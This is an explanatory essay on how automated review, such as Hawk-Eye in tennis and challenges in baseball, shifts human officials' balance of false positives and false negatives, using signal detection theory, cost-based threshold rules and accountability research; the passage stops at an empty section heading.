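# How automated review shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives in human decisions

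## Two kinds of error, and how a moved threshold differs from better judgment

In automated review, a machine checks a decision after a person has made it and can overturn the decision or flag it as wrong. The review is meant to remove mistakes, but a person who knows it is coming may decide differently, which can change the kind of mistakes they make as well as the number.

When a tennis ball lands within two centimetres of the baseline, the line judge has to call it at once and can make two kinds of error. Letting play go on when the ball landed out is a mistaken "in" call, and shouting "out" when it landed in is a mistaken "out" call. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, found that officials got about a third of these close calls wrong before players could ask for a review. A judge who calls "in" whenever in doubt will make fewer mistaken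 "out" calls but more mistaken "in" calls. To make fewer of both, the judge has to see the bounce better.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a "yes" when the thing looked for is absent, and a false negative is a "no" when it is present. The terms apply to any yes-or-no question. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists many such questions, from whether a suitcase holds explosives to whether a tax return justifies an audit.

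Whether a mistake is a false positive or a false negative depends on what counts as "positive", which is a matter of convention. A mistaken "out" call is a false positive if the line judge's job is to spot balls that land out, but a false negative if the job is to confirm balls that land in. In medicine, "positive" normally means that the disease is present, because that is what doctors are looking for. Courts have no settled convention, so in a bail hearing the "positive" could be that the defendant will flee or that the defendant will come back. Where the convention is in doubt, it is safer to name a mistake by what the person said, as in "mistaken 'out' call".

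Error rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 women attend a screening clinic, 10 of whom have breast cancer, and a radiologist misses 2 of the 10 and wrongly recalls 198 of the other 990. Both error rates are 20%, because each rate counts mistakes only among the cases where that mistake was possible. As shares of everyone screened, the missed cancers are 0.2% and the wrong recalls are 19.8%, or 99 wrong recalls for each missed cancer. Studies of review use both kinds of figure, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge the balance between the errors.

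### Review, advice and monitoring

Under automated review, a person decides first, without seeing the machine's answer, and the machine can then change the outcome. In tennis, the line judge calls the ball without seeing the assessment from Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras. A player may then ask for a review of the call, known as a challenge, and a large screen in the stadium displays the landing point. If Hawk-Eye's result differs from the judge's call, the call is publicly overturned.

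Advice comes before the decision, as when a radiologist reads a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer before giving an opinion on a mammogram. Swets and colleagues liken such an estimate to a second opinion. The radiologist can follow or ignore it, and no later step reverses the result.

Monitoring records or grades a decision without changing it. Baseball used a camera system, QuesTec, for monitoring well before it had review. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from the system Major League Baseball adopted in 2026, which can reverse an umpire's call during the game.

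The distinction limits the possible explanations when behaviour changes. A person who decides differently after advice may simply have learned something about the case. Review offers no such information at the moment of the initial decision, so a change in that decision has to come from what the person stands to lose, how much care they take, or what earlier corrections taught them. Real arrangements do overlap. Television commentators were already using Hawk-Eye replays to expose bad calls before players were allowed to challenge them, so tennis officials went from public exposure to public exposure plus reversal. Comparing the two periods measures only the effect of adding reversal.

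### Signal detection theory

Researchers use signal detection theory to tell a moved threshold from better judgment. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it. The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number, which is higher the more positive the case looks.

Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease often accompanied by high pressure in the eye. In their invented figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. The pressures in each group form a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the two curves overlap between 10 and 40. A pressure of 25 could come from either group, so even a careful doctor who knows only the pressure will make mistakes. The doctor can choose the threshold, the pressure at or above which the answer is "glaucoma". With the threshold at 30, some diseased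 eyes fall below it (false negatives) and some normal eyes reach it (false positives). Lowering it to 20 catches more disease but also labels more healthy eyes as diseased.

Most decisions don't involve an instrument such as a pressure gauge. A line judge, for example, has only a private impression of where the ball bounced. The theory still applies, because the impression varies around the truth much as a measurement does. Wixted (2026) stresses in *Signal Detection Theory* that a wrong answer, on this view, need not be a guess. A judge who wrongly calls a ball out may really have seen it land out.

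Two numbers describe a decision-maker. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the person cannot tell the two states apart. The threshold, called the criterion and written c, is the distance between the person's cut-off and the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0 the person favours neither answer. A person with a negative c says "yes" on weaker evidence, and a person with a positive c requires stronger evidence.

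Nobody has to look inside the judge's head to estimate these, since two observable rates are enough. Let H be the share of positive cases that get a "yes", and F the share of negative cases that get a "yes". Let z(p) be the function that converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have it built in. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

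d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In their example H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5: good discrimination, with a lean towards "yes". (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which turns the meaning of c around. It is worth checking before comparing two papers.)

For a fixed d', each possible threshold produces one pair of H and F. Plotting all the pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It climbs from the bottom left corner, where the person never says "yes", to the top right, where the person always does. Changing the threshold moves a person along the curve, while becoming more sensitive moves them to a higher curve. The area under the curve is another measure of sensitivity. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen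 positive case looks more positive than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses at random and about 0.76 when d' = 1.

Swets and colleagues give two pairs of rates for mammography but don't say whether they lie on the same curve. Under a strict threshold, the radiologist finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of women without cancer. Under a lenient threshold, the rates are 95% and 50%. The formulas give a d' of 1.68 for the first pair and 1.64 for the second, so the two pairs lie on nearly the same curve. The lenient radiologist is therefore no better at reading mammograms, but finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and raises 30 more false alarms for every 100 women without cancer.

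Percentage correct can't separate a moved threshold from better judgment. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who have to say whether they saw a face earlier. One recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones, for a score of 84%. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces but also to half of the new ones, for a score of 74%. Both tell old faces from new ones about equally well, with a d' of about 2. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the second person's threshold, which is one standard deviation lower.

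A remedy for a moved threshold can fail if the real problem is a weaker ability to tell cases apart, and vice versa. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, rather than tired eyes missing faults. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite work on juries in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

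The theory assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and d' is a pure measure of sensitivity only if they are. If one is wider, d' will change even when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can't detect this from yes-or-no answers alone; they need graded answers, such as confidence ratings, that give several points on the ROC curve. The formulas also break down when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily with few cases. A common correction is to add half a case to each count of "yes" answers and one case to each total before calculating the rates. Where an instrument has recorded how far each case lay from the true boundary, researchers can do without the bell curves and instead fit a curve to the calls, reading the threshold from its position and the sensitivity from its steepness, as Lee and colleagues do for baseball umpires.

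### Where the threshold ought to lie

No threshold is correct in itself. The best one depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the case is positive, given everything the person has seen. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra cost compared with the right answer. Saying "yes" goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Saying "no" goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. "Yes" is the cheaper answer when

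(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the rule

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the rule in this form, following the computer scientist Charles Elkan. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the person should say whatever is more likely to be true. When a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 0.2. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how bad one mistake would have to be relative to the other to justify it. A radiologist who recalls every woman whose probability of cancer exceeds 5% is acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a needless recall. At a threshold of 2%, the ratio is 49.

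Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove the same result for computer classifiers and state its conditions. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that among cases with a stated probability of 30%, about 30% turn out positive. The decision on each case also has to be independent of the others. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds can't admit an eleventh patient, whatever the relative harms of a false positive and a false negative, so the number of beds sets the threshold.

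The rule has a second form that separates what the person saw in this case from what the person knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the case is positive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is negative. On the picture of two bell curves it is the height of the positive curve divided by the height of the negative one. In the glaucoma example it is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20. Let π be the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π), so the condition for "yes" becomes

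likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FP / C_FN].

For two equally wide bell curves, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e raised to the power c × d', which relates the costs to the measured c.

Base rates can move the best threshold a long way. Suppose d' = 1, the two kinds of error are equally bad, and one case in ten is positive. The person makes the fewest errors by calling a case positive only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9, which puts c at about 2.2. At that threshold, the person finds fewer than 5 of every 100 positive cases. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, this offsets the base rate, so c returns to 0 and the person finds 69 of every 100.

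A threshold can move for more than one reason. A line judge might call more close balls in because mistaken "out" calls have become more unpleasant to make, or because the judge has come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that most close balls land in. The formula gives the same shift in either case, so researchers can't identify the cause from the calls alone.

### A worked example

For example, a person with d' = 1 and a centred threshold (c = 0) judges 100 positive cases and 100 negative ones. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c = 0.5 and z(F) = −d'/2 − c = −0.5, so H is 69% and F is 31%. The person misses 31 of the positive cases and wrongly says "yes" to 31 of the negative ones.

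Next, the threshold falls to c = −0.3 while sensitivity stays the same. Sensitivity then rises to 1.2 at the new threshold. The totals in the table come from unrounded figures.

| | d' | c | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Lower threshold | 1.0 | −0.3 | 21 | 42 | 63 |
| Lower threshold, higher sensitivity | 1.2 | −0.3 | 18 | 38 | 57 |

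Between the first row and the second, false negatives fall by nearly a third and false positives rise by more than a third. Accuracy only goes from 69% to 68%, so an employer who tracked accuracy alone would see almost no change.

Whether the shift is a fault depends on how bad each kind of error is for the employer. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, c = −0.3 is the right threshold if a false negative is about 1.35 times as bad as a false positive, but the wrong one if a false positive is worse.

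In the third row, the person has become better at the task and makes fewer mistakes in total, but false positives are still almost a quarter higher than at the starting point. If a false positive does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false negative, the person in the third row does more harm overall than the person in the first. Anyone evaluating a review system therefore can't conclude from fewer errors and greater sensitivity alone that decisions have improved.

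### How before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most evidence on automated review comes from comparing decisions made before and after a system was introduced. These decisions can differ for reasons unrelated to how people responded to the system.

The mix of cases may have changed. If the person in the table's first row, with d' = 1 and c = 0, judged 50 positive cases and 150 negative ones, they would make about 15 false negatives and 46 false positives, instead of 31 of each. Judging by the counts alone, the threshold would seem to have fallen sharply, even though it had not moved. Comparing error rates within each type of case corrects for the change in mix, but not for cases becoming harder. Almog and colleagues therefore checked whether the tennis balls had become harder to call. Balls within 100 mm of a line made up 3.66% of all bounces before review and 3.53% after, and average speed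 differed by less than 1 km/h. The tournaments were less alike, since the sample from before review leaned towards the bigger events, and the analysis has to adjust for that.

An umpire's measured accuracy can change because the definition of a correct call changes. In baseball, when a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. In 2026 the league introduced challenges and also redefined the zone as a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its bottom at 27% and its top at 53.5% of the batter's height. The published pitch coordinates also moved from the front of the plate to its midpoint. These changes could have raised or lowered an umpire's measured accuracy even if the umpire called pitches exactly as before. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated where each earlier pitch had crossed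 the midpoint and measured all twelve seasons against one fixed zone. They also found that umpires' thresholds and sensitivity were already drifting before 2026, so they compared that season with a projection of the 2015–2025 trend, because a simple comparison with 2025 would have attributed changes to review that were under way without it.

A related problem arises when the system being tested also helps to determine the right answers. Swets and colleagues warn against this because the system's results are then partly scored against themselves. The danger is small in tennis, since Hawk-Eye has a reported average error of 3.6 mm and a ball is 67 mm across, though that error matters when a ball lands within a few millimetres of the line. In other fields the right answer may be missing altogether. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have returned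 to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases ever get a right answer.

Once review exists, official records often contain only the corrected outcome, not the person's initial decision. In the second row of the worked example, there are 21 false negatives and 42 false positives. Suppose that review overturns half of the false positives and none of the false negatives, so the record now contains 21 errors of each type. Anyone who applied the formulas to this record would find a centred threshold and a d' of 1.6, and would wrongly conclude that the person had become far more perceptive and had no bias. The person's sensitivity was still 1, and their threshold had fallen.

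Lee and colleagues recovered the initial decisions by flipping the recorded result of every overturned pitch. In tennis, the ball-tracking data did not identify which calls had survived a challenge, so Almog and colleagues matched the data to separate challenge records, linking 2,038 of 2,108 challenges, and checked the method against match videos. Studying only the challenged calls would have been easier but could mislead, because players choose which calls to challenge. If they challenge more boldly, a smaller share of challenges will succeed, even if the officials are calling exactly as before.

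Finally, a single accuracy figure can conceal changes that run in opposite directions. In the unadjusted tennis counts from Almog and colleagues, initial errors on balls within 100 mm of a line fell from 13.9 to 12.5 per 100 calls after review began, while mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is implicitly a cost measure that gives both kinds of error the same weight. In criminal sentencing, using it means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal systems would accept. Yet in their survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

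## Why the prospect of being overruled moves the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad the consequences of each kind of error are, and a line judge who weighs those consequences, knowingly or not, will tend to weigh the ones they face personally. A mistaken call can bring an argument with a player, jeers from the crowd or an unflattering replay on television. Review changes these consequences because some errors that would have stood now end in a public reversal. If the consequences of mistaken "in" calls and mistaken "out" calls change by different amounts, the threshold that suits the judge moves, even though the bounce is no easier or harder to see.

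### The private cost of an error

For each type of error j, let S_j be what the error costs the judge if it stands, and R_j what it costs the judge if review overturns it. Let q_j be the correction fraction, the share of such errors that review overturns. A correct call costs nothing. At the moment of the call the judge can't know whether review will catch a mistake, so the expected private cost is a weighted average of the two outcomes:

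L_j = (1 − q_j) × S_j + q_j × R_j

If p is the probability that the ball landed in, "in" is the cheaper call when

p > L_in / (L_in + L_out).

This is the earlier rule for the best threshold, with the judge's own costs in it. A lower threshold means more "in" calls.

R_j covers everything that follows a reversal from the judge's point of view: the embarrassment, any dispute over what happens next, any mark on the judge's record, less whatever relief there is in seeing the right call prevail. S_j covers the discomfort of an error that nobody puts right. Only the difference between them matters for the effect of review, as the same formula shows when rearranged:

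L_j = S_j + q_j × (R_j − S_j)

If being overruled hurts a judge more than an error that stands, review makes errors hurt the judge more on average, and this effect grows as review catches more errors. If being overruled hurts less, review makes errors hurt less on average. If both hurt equally, review doesn't change how much errors hurt the judge, however many it catches.

Suppose that review overturns a third of mistaken "in" calls and a fifth of mistaken "out" calls, and that the judge receives a penalty of 1 for each error of either type that stands. The table shows three cases. Its last two columns give the errors made before review, per 100 balls that landed out and per 100 that landed in, for a judge with d' = 1 who sees equal numbers of each. All the figures are illustrative.

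| | L_in | L_out | Threshold | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 31 | 31 |
| An overturned error costs 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 38 | 25 |
| An overturned error costs 3 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 25 | 37 |
| An overturned "in" costs 1, an overturned "out" costs 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.38 | 49 | 17 |

When an overturned error carries no penalty, a mistaken "in" call hurts the judge only in the two-thirds of cases where it stands, so L_in is 0.67. A mistaken "out" call stands four times in five, so L_out is 0.80. The threshold is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.45. The judge now leans towards "in" because review is more likely to correct a mistaken "in" call than a mistaken "out" call.

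If an overturned error of either type carries a loss of 3, compared with 1 for an error that stands, L_in is two-thirds of 1 plus a third of 3, or 1.67, and L_out is 1.40. The threshold rises to about 0.54. The correction fractions haven't changed, but the judge now leans away from "in" because that call is more likely to be overturned.

In the last case, an overturned "in" call is no worse than one that stands, while an overturned "out" call carries a loss of 4. L_in stays at 1.00, L_out rises to 1.60, and the threshold falls to about 0.38. Review catches mistaken "out" calls less often, but having one overturned is so unpleasant that the judge avoids making them.

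The threshold falls in both the first and the last of these cases. An observer who saw only that officials had begun to call more close balls in could not tell whether they were relying on review to clean up after them or dreading one particular kind of reversal. When a standing error of either type costs the same amount S, the threshold falls whenever

q_in × (R_in − S) < q_out × (R_out − S),

and a great many combinations of costs satisfy that. The direction of a shift therefore doesn't reveal its motive. Even someone who knew both correction fractions exactly would learn only that some weighted comparison of the two reversal costs had come out one way.

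The same change in costs affects hard cases much more than easy ones. A judge with d' = 3 makes about 7 errors of each type without review, and would make about 9 mistaken "in" calls and 5 mistaken "out" calls under the costs in the table's last row. That change is far smaller than the one from 31 of each to 49 and 17. When the evidence is good, the judge rarely assigns a ball a probability between 0.38 and 0.50, so moving the threshold across that range alters few calls. A study that averages over all balls could miss the effect, because most balls land nowhere near a line.

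The model holds the correction fractions fixed, a simplification that matters in sports where players choose what to challenge. If a judge starts calling more balls in, players may come to distrust "in" calls and challenge them more often, which raises q_in and changes the private costs again. The model gives the judge's best threshold for players' current behavior, but the threshold and that behavior can take a while to settle.

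### When attention has a price

The table holds d' at 1 throughout, which assumes the judge can choose a threshold but not how closely to look. The economic theory of rational inattention allows for both choices. People can learn more about a case by attending more closely, but attention is tiring, so they attend only as closely as the stakes justify. Some mistakes then result from a choice, because the person could have avoided them by concentrating harder but didn't find it worthwhile.

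A 2024 version of the tennis study by Almog and colleagues applies the theory to line calls. An official gets a utility of 1 from a correct call, whether or not a player challenges it, and 0 from an error that nobody challenges. An error that review overturns gives 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being overruled by the machine. (This c is unrelated to the criterion c of signal detection theory.) Mistaken "in" and "out" calls each have their own c.

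If c = 0, an overturned error gives the official a utility of 1, the same as a correct call, so the official cares only that the final decision is right. If c = −1, the utility is 0, the same as for an error that stands, because the relief of seeing the mistake corrected exactly cancels the discomfort of exposure. If c is below −1, the official would rather the mistake had gone unnoticed. Almog and colleagues expect c never to be above 0, since that would mean preferring an overturned error to a correct call.

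Relative to a correct call, these values imply a private loss of 1 for an error that stands and −c for one that is overturned. If players challenge a given error with probability η, the expected loss from that error is 1 − η(1 + c). In the table, c is 0 for both errors in the first case and −3 for both in the second. In the third, c is −1 for mistaken "in" calls and −4 for mistaken "out" calls.

The official in the model starts with a belief about how often such balls land in, decides how closely to watch, gets a noisy impression of the bounce, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and then makes the call that looks better. Watching closely has a cost proportional to how much it reduces the official's uncertainty on average, which the model measures with the formula that Claude Shannon devised for information. The price per unit is κ (kappa). At the best level of attention, the official's calls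 satisfy two conditions:

P(in, given an "in" call) / P(in, given an "out" call) = e^(L_out / κ)

P(out, given an "out" call) / P(out, given an "in" call) = e^(L_in / κ)

The first condition concerns balls that landed in. The larger the penalty for mistakenly calling them "out", relative to the effort of paying attention, the rarer these balls must be among the "out" calls compared with the "in" calls. The second condition applies the same rule to balls that landed out and are mistakenly called "in". Raising both penalties makes the official better at telling the two kinds of ball apart, and raising only one also shifts the balance between "in" and "out" calls.

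The results for the three cases change when the judge can adjust how closely to watch. With an attention penalty of κ = 1.25, there are again 31 errors of each type without review. When an overturned error carries no penalty, the judge's own penalties for both types of error fall, so the judge watches less closely. A d' calculated from the resulting calls drops from 1.0 to about 0.7, and total errors rise from 62 to 74, of which 52 are mistaken "in" calls. When an overturned error carries a penalty of 3, d' rises to about 1.5 and total errors fall to 47.

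In the third case d' rises to about 1.2, but total errors barely change, at 63. The judge makes 53 mistaken "in" calls and only 10 mistaken "out" calls, because nearly all the extra attention goes into avoiding the reversal the judge dreads. The threshold fell in both the first and third cases, but sensitivity fell in the first and rose in the third, so measuring both threshold and sensitivity can separate motives that look the same from the threshold alone.

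When a serve is so fast that concentrating harder doesn't make the bounce any clearer, an official who dreads one kind of reversal can do little except change the threshold. Total errors may then go up. Almog and colleagues warned in the 2024 version of their paper that distorting the penalties for errors is most dangerous where performance is hardest to improve.

Recovering c from real calls takes strong assumptions. If researchers assume only that attention takes some effort, without a formula for how much, they can only put limits on one penalty, and those limits depend on the value of the other. Using Shannon's formula, Almog and colleagues could estimate each penalty as a single number, well below −1 for mistaken "out" calls and close to 0 for mistaken "in" calls. They also allowed the effort to differ between balls that land in and balls that land out, because a moving object tends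 to look further along its path than it is, which makes some "in" balls look out.

### Five channels

The private-cost formula does not explain why a reversal is painful or welcome. There are five possible explanations, and their predictions partly differ.

| Channel | Threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | Moves, but the direction depends on whether a reversal is worse than a standing error | No effect of its own |
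| Unequal remedies | Away from the error that is more awkward to put right | Higher, if the awkwardness raises the stakes |
| Embarrassment and career concern | Away from the error that review exposes more often | Higher |
| Safety net | Towards the error that review corrects more often | Lower |
| Learning | Away from the error the person has most often seen overturned | Higher, if the feedback is good |

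Review may expose one kind of error more often than the other, either because of how the machine works or because of who can ask for a review and what they can see. Clay-court tennis had such an imbalance before Hawk-Eye. The ball leaves a mark on clay, and players could ask the chair umpire to inspect it, but they couldn't cross the net to look. The player receiving a shot could see the mark directly and had good reason to protest if an out ball was called in. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials could therefore pass some of the responsibility to the receiver by calling more balls in, which is one reason the researchers left clay tournaments out of their comparison.

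The prospect of being overruled can move the threshold when one error is easier to correct than the other, even if review catches both equally often and spectators don't care who made them. In tennis, reversing an "in" call usually settles the point, but an "out" call has already stopped play, so reversing it may leave the umpire with a contentious decision about whether to replay the point.

Embarrassment and career concern both make a reversal worse than a mistake that goes unnoticed. Embarrassment depends on who is watching, while career concern depends on whether the employer counts reversals when deciding on promotions, and can be strong even if every reversal happens in private. Tennis partly separates the two, since the authorities didn't use Hawk-Eye results to grade officials for the first couple of years. Officials faced giant screens and angry players from the start, but had less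 reason to fear for their certification. They still had some reason to worry, because the people who grade officials could see the reversals by watching matches.

Review can also have the opposite effect by acting as a safety net. If someone else will fix the mistake, the person has less to lose by making it and less reason to concentrate. This is the usual worry about automated review. Under the formula, review weakens the incentive to avoid a given type of error only if an overturned error hurts the person less than one that stands. A high correction fraction isn't enough, because if reversals are humiliating, a machine that catches nearly every error will make people more careful.

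Learning can also move the threshold, even if the consequences of each error stay the same. A person who sees several of their "out" calls overturned may conclude that they have been seeing balls too far out, and adjust. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. But challenges reveal a biased sample of a person's mistakes. With the correction fractions from the example, a judge who made 30 errors of each type would see 10 "in" calls and 6 "out" calls overturned. A judge who treated these counts as representative would raise the threshold to correct an imbalance that didn't exist.

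Learning is hard to distinguish from embarrassment in a single before-and-after comparison, because both push people away from the errors they have seen exposed. The timing of the change can help separate them, since the threat of a reversal exists from the first day of review, whereas lessons accumulate with each overturned call. Switching review off would also help, because what people have learned should outlast the threat. However, people may need months to find out how unpleasant reversals are, and a learned adjustment can fade, so neither test is perfect.

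None of the five channels requires the reviewer to be a machine. Almog and colleagues say that they can't separate a response to algorithmic review from a response to review in general with their data. Hawk-Eye checked calls in real time, faster and more accurately than human reviewers could, which raises the correction fractions. People may also have feelings about being corrected by a computer in particular, which would enter the model through R_j.

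### Monitoring and accountability

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem in workplaces where an employer can check on staff but doesn't correct each mistake as it happens. Their standard model treats employees as "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this with an experiment that varied how closely an employer monitored call-centre staff. A significant fraction of employees shirked more when monitoring was weaker, as the model predicts, but others did not. A model of private costs may likewise describe some officials well and others hardly at all, and an average shift in the threshold can hide this difference.

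In the private-cost model, pure monitoring can raise the private cost of an error because it exposes the mistake without providing the relief of correction. Review both exposes and corrects the error, and Almog and colleagues note that these two functions can have opposing effects. The call-centre results therefore apply only partly here. They also concern opportunism, which an employer wants less of, whereas a line judge can't make fewer calls of one kind without making more of the other.

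Psychologists have studied the broader question of accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for a decision. Tetlock and Mellers analyse it with signal detection theory, using the example of intelligence analysts who must judge whether a country is secretly developing nuclear weapons. They imagine three analysts who are equally able to read the evidence but have different thresholds. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, one weighs the two errors equally, and one accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm. Accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it improves how analysts process information or what information they use.

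Tetlock and Mellers cite an extreme version of the first analyst. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US vice president Dick Cheney reportedly held that even a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon was too much. By the threshold rule, acting at 1% treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone may sincerely weigh the stakes that way, but an analyst who expects to lose their job over a miss and nothing over a false alarm will behave the same way.

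Many experiments suggest that scrutiny can make people think worse, a possibility the argument so far has left out. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this literature to work out when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously. In other studies, accountable people became more defensive, kept putting money into losing investments and avoided risk or ambiguity rather indiscriminately. Hall (2015) adds research linking accountability to more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

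One of the harmful effects fits poorly with rational inattention. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountability made people more easily distracted by cues that carried little information. They may well have been trying harder, but putting the extra effort into evidence that didn't deserve it. In the tennis model, higher stakes increase attention, and more attention always improves accuracy. If extra effort can instead go to the wrong cues, a person who dreads a reversal may concentrate more without getting better at telling the cases apart.

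Accountability helps only under narrow conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of it don't improve judgment. For it to help, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". In experiments, he found that people in this position often practise "preemptive self-criticism", looking for holes in their own case before anyone else can and paying particular attention to evidence that doesn't fit.

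Automated review meets some of these conditions. Officials know about it before they decide, and a camera system has no opinions for them to cater to. But the players and the crowd do have opinions, and review that mostly catches one type of error resembles an audience with known views, because officials can work out which way to lean to avoid trouble. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, observed something similar among staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to.

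Judging people by results alone can also punish bad luck, because some errors are unavoidable when the evidence overlaps. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish process accountability, which examines how a person reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which examines only whether it was right. Automated review of a line call is almost purely outcome accountability, because the judge can't explain that the view was poor or that the call was reasonable given what could be seen. But process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

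People can also improve a measured outcome without improving anything else. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company as a whole. Similarly, an official whose employer counts reversals can lower the count without getting more calls right, by leaning towards errors that players rarely challenge.

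## Errors that are unequally awkward to correct: line calls in tennis

Professional tennis first let players challenge line calls in March 2006, at the Nasdaq-100 Open in Key Biscayne, Florida, and the US Open followed later that year. The change came partly because of Serena Williams's loss to Jennifer Capriati at the 2004 US Open, after a run of disputed calls in the final set, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024). Under the new rules, a player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye upheld the official's call. The crowd sometimes clapped along to the countdown before Hawk-Eye's result appeared.

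### Why one reversal is harder than the other

When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the challenger wins the point. An "out" call stops the rally, so if it is overturned, the chair umpire has to either replay the point or award it to the challenger, in effect guessing how the rally would have ended. One of the players will usually feel cheated. Almog and colleagues write that these rulings often outraged the players and the audience.

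Mistaken "out" calls also cut rallies short before 2006, but nobody could prove the mistake on the spot, so the umpire did not have to choose a remedy. In the private-cost formula, the new rules made R_out, the cost to the official of an overturned "out" call, high and R_in, the equivalent for an "in" call, much lower. Almog and colleagues found no sign, even anecdotal, that the men's tour punished officials whose calls led to these rulings. If officials did begin to avoid such rulings, it was probably more because the rulings were unpleasant than because officials feared for their careers.

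### How the study reconstructed the calls

The study covers 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In 109 of the matches, players couldn't challenge calls. These can be compared with the rest because Hawk-Eye's cameras were already recording at seven tournaments without challenges, six in 2005 and one at Queen's Club in London in 2006. Almog and colleagues don't know whether the officials at these tournaments were aware of the recording.

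The data include the position of 474,097 bounces and the winner of each point, but not what the officials called, so the researchers had to work out the initial calls from what happened next. They counted a mistaken "in" call if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, or if at least three more strokes followed an out bounce. They counted a mistaken "out" call if every stroke landed in but the last player to hit the ball lost the point, or if a player had to serve again although the previous ball had landed in. If a challenge had succeeded, they first restored the original call.

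In videos of 43 matches, the two rules for mistaken "in" calls were right 98% and 96% of the time, and the two for mistaken "out" calls were right 92% and 86% of the time. The least accurate rule, based on repeated serves, also flags points interrupted for other reasons, such as a serve that clips the net. When the ball landed more than 40 mm from the line, only 7 of the 23 points this rule flagged were real errors, so the researchers applied it only to closer balls.

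The count of mistaken "out" calls is therefore probably a little too high near the line and too low farther in. This affects the exact ratio of the two errors more than the change between the two periods, because the rules should fail about equally often in both.

The study also can't track individual officials. A full crew has a chair umpire and nine line judges, and the chair umpire can overrule a line judge before a player challenges the call. Since the data don't show when this happened, every figure describes the crew as a whole.

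### The shift on the closest balls

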